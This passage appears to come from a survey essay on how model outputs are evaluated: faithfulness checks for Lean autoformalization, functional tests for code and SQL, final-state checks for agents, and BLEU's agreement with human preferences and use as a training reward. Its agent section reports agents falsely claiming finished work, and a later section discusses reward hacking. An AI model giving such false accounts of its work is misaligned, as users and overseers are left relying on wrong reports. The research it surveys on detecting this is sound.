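The last version has the right conclusion but omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Without that condition the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a function could reach its maximum. The original sentence also leaves the condition unstated, as mathematicians do, but a faithful translation has to include it.

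### Testing a statement by its consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh call such changes of meaning drift. Their definition of faithfulness allows for the fact that a sentence has many good formalizations. For a sentence $N$, they imagine a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_N$ over all the formal statements $I$ that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate $F$ is $\varepsilon$-faithful if

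$$\sum_{I\,:\ \mathcal{T} \vdash F \leftrightarrow I} \mathcal{D}_N(I)\ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon$$

The sum is the total probability of the formalizations that the theory $\mathcal{T}$ (here, Lean with its mathematical library) proves equivalent to $F$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the candidate must be equivalent to 95% of the acceptable formalizations, weighted by probability.

The paper describes four classes of drift, including quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") in the wrong order, missing conditions, and wrong conversions between types of object. An object's type can change the result of a calculation. In Lean, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 0 if both are natural numbers. In a pilot with 400 outputs from a leading autoformalization system, the four classes covered 94% of the drift that people found. On graduate-level analysis, 19% of the system's outputs had drifted.

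Nobody can list all the acceptable formalizations, so Mohammad and Sheikh test what a candidate implies and what implies it. A language model reads the original sentence and writes probes, which are statements whose logical relation to the original it predicts. The method translates these into Lean, and Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each attempted proof. For a set of probes $\mathcal{P}$, the candidate's "fingerprint" consists of two sets:

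$$\Phi_F^{+} = \{P \in \mathcal{P} : \mathcal{T} \vdash F \to P\}, \qquad \Phi_F^{-} = \{P \in \mathcal{P} : \mathcal{T} \vdash P \to F\}$$

The first contains the probes that the candidate implies, and the second contains the probes that imply the candidate. If they differ from what the original sentence would suggest, the candidate has probably drifted.

One of their cases is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The candidate left out the word "closed", so it implied that $1/x$ is uniformly continuous on the open interval $(0, 1)$. This is false because the curve gets steeper without limit near 0. A probe about $1/x$ exposed the error.

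The method needs both directions because a statement that is too strong still implies everything the original does. Using only the forward direction lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.91 to 0.80. To aim the probes at likely errors, the researchers had a program damage the original sentence in a known way, such as by dropping a condition, and had the language model write probes that would distinguish the original from the damaged copy.

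They tested the method on DriftBench, a collection of sentences with Lean candidates and expert-checked reference formalizations. Each method below wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful candidates, except type checking, which flagged 2%:

| Method | Drifted candidates detected |
|---|---|
| Type checking | 11.4% |
| BLEU against the reference formalization | 30.1% |
| Attempting a proof | 41.2% |
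| Translating back into ordinary language and comparing | 58.9% |
| LLM judge | 63.3% |
| Aimed probes | 89.6% |

BLEU missed about 70% of the drifted candidates, even though it compared them with a correct formalization. The LLM judge, which was given only the sentence and the candidate, detected twice as many as BLEU did.

The paper's summary gives the 41.2% as the result for type checking, but the results table lists it under attempted proofs. The summary also gives the benchmark's size as 2,183 pairs, while the breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132. More seriously, the researchers created the drifted candidates with the same kinds of mechanical changes they used to aim the probes, so the 89.6% may be too high.

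A second set of 384 candidates, written by a model, is a fairer test. Two experts labelled them, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the experts was 0.77 for the probes and 0.58 for the LLM judge. The paper reports no BLEU result for this set.

The probes also accepted a candidate that seems to state a different theorem, though Mohammad and Sheikh consider it a mere difference in convention. The original theorem concerns groups, which are structures like the integers under addition, where every addition can be undone. It states that if a map between groups respects the operation and sends only zero to zero, then it sends no two elements to the same place. The candidate used monoids, where additions need not be reversible. The statement is false if the map starts from a monoid. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers to their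 sums sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1.

In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) had several models formalize statements from 103 graduate textbooks, which gives an idea of how common drift is in harder material. For every model, fewer than half of the theorems, examples and exercises that compiled (passed Lean's checks on the statement) were also judged faithful. The model with the highest compile rate (27.3%) had the lowest share of compiled statements judged faithful (8.4%). These figures are rough because a language model judged faithfulness, and its verdicts matched people's on only 75% of a test set of statements. The models tested were also fairly small, so the strongest current models may do better.

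### Proving that two formal statements agree

If a trusted reference formalization exists, a program can try to prove that the candidate and the reference imply each other. This check handles rewordings much better than BLEU. But it can also accept unrelated statements, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq*. For example, Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Each statement logically implies the other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion from the library. A stronger prover will find such proofs for more pairs.

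The same objection applies to the definition of $\varepsilon$-faithfulness. The theorem about maxima and its trivial swapped version are both provable in Lean, so Lean can prove them equivalent, and the swapped version counts as faithful under the formula. The probes can still detect such a candidate in practice, probably because each proof attempt is limited to 30 seconds and a small set of strategies.

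*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compares two formal statements by trying to prove each from the other, with limits on how the proof can be done. Its BEqL check uses a Lean command that normally searches the whole library for a result that finishes the proof, but allows it to use only the other statement. BEq+ adds more strategies, such as matching the conclusions of the two statements and then trying to derive the conditions of one from those of the other. A pair passes only if both proofs succeed.

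BEqL and BEq+ were both tested on ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 model-written formalizations with human labels. Every candidate that BEqL accepted was correct, but it accepted only 30.9% of the correct ones. BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the correct ones, and 98.0% of the candidates it accepted were correct. Because both metrics rejected more than half of the correct candidates, a rejection is weak evidence that a particular candidate is wrong. This matters less when comparing systems. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, the share of outputs that BEq+ accepted correlated at 0.974 with human-judged accuracy, compared with 0.655 for the share that passed type checking.

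Li et al. and Poiroux et al. both cite a 2023 finding from ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, that BLEU did not track expert judgments of accuracy.

In a small study, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini paraphrases of the ProofNet exercises in place of the original sentences. Its BLEU score rose from 10 to 15 (out of 100), but the share of outputs that compiled on the first try fell from 9.7% to about 7%. The paraphrases came from models that had translated the reference formalizations into ordinary language, so they may have led GPT-4o-mini toward the references' wording. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU and the compile rate both rose.

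Li and colleagues' method, SemantEq, accepts a pair of statements only if each can be reached from the other through a chain of permitted steps. These steps are logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" result from the library, changing variables, and certain simple ways of weakening a statement. A program then checks that the finished proof depends on the assumed statement.

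On the ProofNetVerif test pairs, SemantEq's search program accepted 65.6% of the equivalent candidates and none of the non-equivalent ones. BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent candidates, and 95.8% of its acceptances were correct. Before this comparison, Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, in most cases because their own programs had failed to confirm the pair. These changes could favour SemantEq, but it also accepted more of the equivalent candidates under the original labels, 51.4% compared with 48.8% for BEq+.

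The difference was larger on 100 non-equivalent pairs assembled to provoke false acceptances, for example by adding an extra true claim to a statement. BEq+ accepted 54 of them, and SemantEq accepted none. The set included all ten test pairs that BEq+ had already wrongly accepted, so the 54 is not an estimate of its usual error rate.

They also asked a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to write the proofs. When they asked for any proof that compiles, the model proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the inspection program rejected all 45. When they asked for proofs that actually transform one statement into the other, the inspection program accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and still none of the non-equivalent ones.

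### Similarity scores for code that runs

The usual way to check whether code works is to run it on test inputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and also calculated each solution's BLEU score against a reference solution. For the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of working and failing solutions overlapped considerably. They concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more working programs.

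In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a more recent model and a stricter check. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which calculates a checksum from its intermediate results. The model decompiled the programs, turning machine-level code back into a higher-level form. The researchers then recompiled and ran its output, and counted a translation as correct if its checksum matched the original's.

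To get similarity scores, they compared the recompiled machine-level code with the original. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that also compares the structure of programs and the flow of data through them. They did this both with and without compiler optimization, which rewrites code to run faster:

| Optimization | Metric | Average, correct | Average, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
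| none | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| none | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| none | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| full | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| full | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| full | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Without optimization, the scores did not distinguish correct translations from wrong ones. With full optimization, CodeBLEU scores gave some indication of correctness, but far too little to judge a single program. The comparison covers only outputs that compiled, and random programs may differ from the code people write. However, the errors were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

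*CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of programs that run several processes at once, found the same overlap. Correct programs had a somewhat higher median CodeBLEU score, 0.536, but some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. Two older models averaged 0.47 to 0.50 despite very low pass rates, while the best models reached only about 0.58.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) includes the example of a program that checks whether a text is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. The program compares each letter with its mirror image and returns "false" at the first mismatch. Replacing "not equal" with "equal" in that comparison produces a program that looks almost identical (0.99 on the paper's scale of surface similarity) but does something else. Another version, which reverses the text and compares the two, scores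 only 0.48 but always gives the same answer as the original.

They then compared four code metrics on three kinds of pairs. The first consisted of a slow and a fast solution to the same problem, and the second of solutions to different problems. For the third, they made small changes to a program until it never gave the same output as the original on 1,000 test inputs. These are the average scores:

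| Metric | Same behaviour | Different problem | Small edit, different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four metrics scored equivalent programs above solutions to a different problem. CrystalBLEU, which ignores word sequences common to most code, separated these two groups especially well. But all four gave their highest scores to the altered programs, just as CodeBERT rated altered programs as nearly identical to the originals. CodeScore scored the altered programs highest even though its developers had trained it to predict the results of running code. Adding misleading pairs to its training data reduced its error on new ones by up to 85%, so part of the problem was probably that the original data contained too few of them.

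### Database queries

A model that answers questions from a database usually writes a query in the language SQL. The simplest check, exact match, compares the query's text with a reference query. As *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out, it gives a score of 0 to a correct query that merely lists its conditions in a different order. If the manager asks for everyone who hasn't paid this month, it makes no difference whether the query mentions the payment or the month first. The more common check is execution match, which runs both queries and compares the results. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) defines it for a generated query $\hat{q}$, a reference query $q^*$ and a database $\mathcal{D}$ as

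$$\text{EX} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(\hat{q}, \mathcal{D}) = R(q^*, \mathcal{D}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the set of rows that a query returns. The order of the rows counts only if the question asks for one. A query that replaces "not paid" with "paid" differs from the reference by one word, but it returns the wrong customers and so scores 0.

### An agent's last message and the state it leaves behind

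An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by changing records or making purchases. Its last message may match the reference "I have paused your music and news subscriptions, as you asked" word for word, even if the agent cancelled them or did nothing. Recent benchmarks therefore compare the final state of the system with the state that the task requires. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, computes a digital fingerprint of the whole database after the conversation and checks that it matches the expected one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 507 business tasks and lets the agent reach the required state by any route.

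These checks reveal many cases in which agents confidently report work they did not finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete in nearly every run, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation, and finished without checking the order's status. A metric that compares final messages would give these agents credit because their messages resemble those of agents that succeeded. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM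 Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now report on such false claims in the documents that accompany their models.

### Errors in the checks themselves

Functional checks can also be wrong, and the most familiar reason is that tests cover only some cases. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked DISTINCT, the command that removes duplicates. The test database contained no duplicates, so the faulty query returned the right result. In their palindrome example, Dristi and Dwyer give the original and altered programs a functional similarity of 0.00, but both programs return "false" for "abc". The altered program does so because the middle letter equals its own mirror image. It would therefore pass every test that used texts like "abc".

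The same happens with larger tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a task that required new, rebuilt and recovered database tables to have the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that it had completed everything. But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before the step that made sure the indexes existed.

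A check of the final state also does not cover what the agent tells the user. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on training agents, two agents failed in their first attempt to deliver files. One admitted this, while the other claimed to have delivered them. Both later delivered the files by another route, so both received the full reward. A user who relied on the false message in the meantime would not rate the two agents equally. *One Success Isn't Reliability* addresses this kind of gap in 30 of its 507 cases by adding a written criterion for the final response.

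Some checks are too strict. *SQLMorph* (2026) argues that execution match penalises a harmless extra column as heavily as a real error. It proposes measuring the share of cells in the result that are correct and the share of the reference's cells that the query found. These scores help diagnose a faulty query, but they bring back the problem with averages. A query that returns 99 of the 100 late payers and one customer who has paid would score 0.99 on both measures, even though the customer who has paid would lose a subscription.

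Execution match also works badly when the correct result can vary. *The Stochastic Shift* tested it on queries that call an AI model as one of their steps. Execution match accepted only 36% of the valid queries on one database system and 25% on another.

References can also be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of the 371 formalizations in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error. A textbook exercise states a theorem for vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's formalization covered only the complex ones. The exercise doesn't specify the numbers because the book had set that convention earlier. An equivalence check against this reference would reject a faithful candidate and accept one that copied the mistake.

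In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and recorded 4,833 findings, including missing conditions and trivially true statements. Correcting the defects raised some reported scores and lowered others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread mistakes in two popular collections of database questions.

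These errors are a good reason to distrust small differences between models on such benchmarks, but not to prefer similarity scores, which rely on the same references and would also reward a copied mistake. Errors in a functional check are also easier to prove and repair. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirmed 398 of their findings mechanically, for example with a counterexample showing that a supposed theorem is false. Someone who notices that a query test has no duplicates can add some, after which any query that needs DISTINCT but lacks it will fail.

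Someone still has to know which conditions matter to the user. If the test omits the second manager's wish to leave schools alone, an agent that stops deliveries to schools will pass. A request such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" has no program to run or final state to inspect, so evaluators have to ask people which answer they prefer.

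## Agreement with human preferences and training on similarity scores

Collecting human judgments takes time and money, so researchers usually collect them for a sample of outputs, check how well a metric's scores match them, and rely on the metric for the rest. Some of these comparisons are the best evidence in favour of similarity metrics. In one, BLEU matched people's preferences between chatbot answers nearly as often as large reward models did, and a model trained to raise its BLEU score became much better at answering requests.

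### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose several systems answer the same requests, and both people and a metric score every answer. Researchers can calculate a correlation per output, from the individual scores, or per system, from each system's average. They can also count the share of pairs that the metric ranks as people do. For two outputs $y_a$ and $y_b$ to the same request, with human scores $h$ and metric scores $m$, the ranking is right if

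$$\big(m(y_a)-m(y_b)\big)\,\big(h(y_a)-h(y_b)\big) > 0$$

The same test with averages shows whether the metric ranks two systems correctly.

A metric can order systems well and single outputs badly because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Say system A's outputs deserve scores 0.02 higher than system B's, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $d$ for the true difference, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of ranking the systems correctly from $n$ outputs each is

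$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For one output each, this is 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. For 500 outputs each, it is 99.9%.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. If a metric scores each of system A's outputs 0.03 too low because A paraphrases more freely, and this ranks A below a worse system, a larger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

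A high correlation can also hide wrong rankings. Suppose people rate four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, while a metric gives them 42, 41, 40 and 39, which reverses the order. If a fifth, terrible system gets a 30 from people and a 10 from the metric, the correlation over all five systems is 0.99, although the metric ranks only four of the ten pairs correctly.

### Correlation studies since 2006

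Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU and human judges could disagree about translation systems. In dialogue, where a remark can have many good replies, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that word-overlap and embedding metrics correlated weakly with human ratings of replies on Twitter, and not at all with ratings of those in technical support chats. The report on the 2022 translation metrics task, whose title includes the words "Stop using BLEU", recommended metrics based on neural networks as better and more robust.

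Oliva and colleagues collected many such studies, and the results often conflict. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE-4 was the most accurate variant of ROUGE for news summaries and ROUGE-1 the least. Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found that ROUGE-1 correlated best on other data.

How well metrics agree with human ratings depends partly on the quality of the outputs. Novikova and colleagues (2017) found that word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but could barely distinguish medium outputs from good ones. Peyrard (2019) found that scores from different ROUGE variants diverged more on highly rated summaries. Metrics validated on the weak systems of 2002 or 2004 may therefore be less informative about current models. Agreement also depends on the quality of the references. In a 2024 comparison of GPT-3 summaries, ROUGE-L scores matched human ratings of faithfulness more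 closely when freelance writers supplied new reference summaries.

### The latest results for translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests metrics every year on new outputs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems each. The organisers chose difficult source texts, and people rated translations of only the half that the systems had translated most differently.

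To measure agreement on systems, Lavie and colleagues compared how strongly the human scores and the metric's scores each indicated that one system was better than another. A metric therefore loses credit for declaring a clear winner when people's ratings leave the matter open. For single outputs, they counted how often a metric ranked two translations of the same text as people did, and treated very close scores as ties. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

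| Measure | What it compares or reads | Systems | Single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source, output | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, based on OpenAI's o3 | source, output, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as judge | source, output | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | output, reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | output, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
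| BLEU | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | output only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

YiSi-1 compares word embeddings, much like BERTScore, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. These three metrics took the top three places for single outputs, ahead of every LLM judge and trained metric. The best LLM judges were clearly better at ranking systems. One possible reason is that the judges make large errors on single translations, but these mostly cancel out, while the similarity metrics make smaller errors that more often go in the same direction.

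Lavie and colleagues had not expected the older metrics to do so well. They suggest several causes, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, but say the result needs more analysis. The result did not depend on how they measured agreement on systems, since a simple count of correctly ranked pairs gave nearly the same figures.

Sentinel-cand, in the bottom row, is a control that scores a translation without using the source or the reference, so it can't check whether the translation is correct. It still reached 0.494 on single outputs, only 0.05 less than BLEU. In separate tests designed to expose weaknesses, research teams found that current metrics can still give too high a score to fluent text that is irrelevant to the source.

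*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models, cites the 2026 findings with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that holds up, evaluating translations well no longer requires the largest commercial models.

### BLEU and people's choices in Chatbot Arena

Chatbots receive requests of every kind, unlike translation systems, which all have the same task. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 900 of these votes, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. The requests came without reference answers, so the researchers had language models write reference answers. They counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as BLEU's choice.

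| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, while its results section gives 77.6%. With 889 usable pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so BLEU with five good references came close to the reward models whichever figure is correct. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

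People tend to vote for longer answers. Always choosing the longer one matched their votes on 65.1% of pairs, which is a more useful baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. BLEU with five references scored 9 points higher than that baseline, a difference of about 80 pairs.

The result depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. With the smallest model's references, BLEU matched human preferences less well than simply choosing the longer answer did. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues found that agreement fell as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). They suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in a long text obscure the useful ones.

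In one of their examples, BLEU gave the better of two answers a higher score. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English, and the reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The better answer also labelled the two languages and gave 6.1 billion in its Ukrainian part, and it scored 0.18. The other answer gave wrong figures and scored 0.10. In another example, an answer in the JSON format the user had asked for scored higher than one in plain sentences.

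Chang and colleagues then sorted 18,219 votes by subject and used references from Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to mathematically equivalent expressions that look different. For example, a correct "0.5" has no text in common with a reference that says "1/2".

The good result for code can be consistent with the experiments in which BLEU barely distinguished working programs from broken ones, because users vote on what they see in a chat and many may not run the code. They may therefore prefer an answer whose program doesn't work.

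### Training a model on BLEU

In their second experiment, Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. They used a method called GRPO. For each request, the model writes a group of outputs, here eight. Each output $y_k$ gets a reward $R_k$, and the method calculates how far it lies above or below the group's average:

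$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely.

The training requests came from a pool of 50,000, mostly about writing, for which reference answers already existed. People had written 45% of the references and language models the rest. The researchers chose the 5,000 requests on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. They then tested the trained models on four benchmarks of varied user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. These are the average scores out of 100:

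| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Copying the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Copying the references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| The developers' own training | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

(For Llama, "none" means a version that had already learned from the 50,000 references, because the original could hardly handle chat.)

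Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and for the larger Qwen model and Llama it worked about as well as the reward model. Random rewards did not help, so the gain was not a side effect of the training method. BLEU was also much faster to calculate, taking 0.0008 seconds per output in the faster of two implementations, compared with 0.039 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

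Training the models to copy the same references for 1,250 steps, as many as in the BLEU training, worked as well as BLEU for Llama and better for both Qwen models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the references, and BLEU is one of several ways to train on them. A test of different references for Qwen2.5-7B, using only the 1,000 hardest requests, supports this. The average score was 45.3 with the original references and 42.4 with Claude's. With Gemini's long references it was 34.6, almost the same as with no training, even though BLEU had agreed with people 69.5% of the time when it used Gemini's references in the first experiment.

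The choice of requests mattered just as much. Training on the 1,000 hardest requests gave 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random ones and 33.4 for the 1,000 easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model.

#### The human comparison

Because GPT-4.1 mini had judged the benchmarks, Chang and colleagues also had two people, both co-authors of the paper, compare 120 answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B with answers from the version trained on the reward model. Neither had helped set up the task or knew which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

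"At least as good" includes ties. The reward model's version won outright in 32.5% of cases for one annotator and 47.5% for the other. In the 63 cases where both annotators had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A large gap between the two models is unlikely given these results, but the comparison is too small to establish that they are equally good.

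#### Accuracy of the facts

The BLEU-trained model also did best on two of three tests of factual accuracy, and about as well as the model trained with the reward model on the third. The tests used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support for each one. Chang and colleagues point out that a good VeriScore does not necessarily mean the answer correctly addresses the question. An answer full of true statements about subscriptions would score well even if the user had asked for an instruction to the billing team.

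### Why near misses hardly affect these results

BLEU did well here, even though it can rank a cancellation above a correct instruction to pause, mainly because of the kind of outputs it compared. Two chatbots given the same request usually attempt the same task, and one answer is more complete, more accurate or better laid out than the other. A strong model's reference contains correct facts and the requested format, so the better answer tends to overlap more with it.

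Near misses are probably rare in such pairs. Chang and colleagues do not report how many there were. But suppose near misses made up 2% of the pairs and BLEU got every one of them wrong. If it got 75.7% of the other pairs right, its overall agreement would be

$$0.98 \cdot 0.757 + 0.02 \cdot 0 = 0.742$$

This is the figure Chang and colleagues measured, and it would be only 1.5 points higher without any near misses. Total failure on near misses would therefore barely change the result.

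Some task changes are easy to detect. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B responded to a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. The exercise shares almost nothing with a reference made up of headlines, so BLEU gives it a low reward. After training on BLEU, the model wrote four headlines.

The training method also suits similarity scores because it only compares outputs for the same request, so it doesn't matter if 0.2 is a good score for one request and a bad score for another. But the scores do have to rank those outputs correctly. Suppose seven of eight outputs put the late payers on hold but use different words from the reference, and each has a BLEU score of 0.1. The eighth cancels their subscriptions in the reference's words and scores 0.9. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the cancellation gets an $A_k$ of 2.6 and each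 correct output gets −0.4. Training would then make the model more likely to cancel subscriptions.

### Learned rewards based on meaning

Other researchers had less success with simple similarity rewards. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained small Qwen models on questions from Reddit, general instructions and writing tasks based on web documents. They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with a reward model and with PrefBERT, a small model of their own that had learned from about 19,000 rated answers how to score an output against a reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, as did four of the authors for a sample of 150 requests. These are the figures for the model with 3 billion parameters:

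| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after it was trained on ROUGE-L or BERTScore, but human ratings hardly changed. The drop was much larger for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose GPT-4 rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

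The metric probably does not explain the contrast with *BLEUBERI*, because Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore as a reward, with five references, and reached an average of 44.2. But the studies had different starting points. Li and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, and many of their references were casual Reddit posts or outputs of an older OpenAI model. Training on similarity to such references can help a model that doesn't yet answer requests properly, but it may do little to improve one that does.

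Li and colleagues also describe models doing a different task from the one requested. In one example, the user asked the model to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics. The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore often responded to such requests with a generic definition of each term. These definitions mention the right subjects and sound like a textbook, but they don't categorize the terms. The model trained on PrefBERT sorted the terms more clearly.

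PrefBERT's reported advantage with human raters was small, but at least one figure in the table must be wrong. Its overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three kinds of request (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), which is impossible for an overall average. If the three separate averages are correct, its real advantage is larger.

Like the older metrics, PrefBERT doesn't take the request as input, but training on its scores can still teach a model to follow some instructions if the reference follows them. The PrefBERT-trained model reliably obeyed limits such as "explain in 2 sentences", which the original model often ignored. A reference that obeys such a limit is short, so a much longer answer will look different from it.

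Embedding similarity also worked as a reward in a narrower setting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, taught a model to translate Tibetan and write Tibetan headlines. They rewarded outputs for their cosine similarity to the reference, but only above a minimum that the model had already reached. LLM judges preferred its headlines to those of a model trained to copy the references, by 16 percentage points in win rate, although its headlines shared fewer n-grams with the references. The task was known in advance, as in the settings the older metrics were designed for.

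Even so, Zhang and colleagues added a separate reward for outputs written entirely in the right script. Their encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings in several languages, so a headline that mixed Tibetan and Chinese could have earned a high reward from cosine similarity alone.

### What models learned to exploit

A model in training can learn to raise its score in ways its developers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Because training searches for outputs with high scores, a weakness in the metric can matter even if ordinary outputs would not reveal it by chance.

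Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers, write critiques and name the better answer. Because there are only two choices, a model can guess correctly even if its critique is bad. When Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right answer, its critique was still flawed in 26% of cases. The researchers therefore gave an extra reward to critiques that resembled a person's critique of the same answers. A language model extracted the main points from both critiques and compared them.

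This similarity score was a good measure at first. On 49 critiques hand-labelled by the researchers, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sound ones with 92% accuracy when it compared their main points with those of the human critique, and 73% when it judged them directly. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 86% with the comparison and 49% without it. Rewarding similarity also improved the trained models' choices.

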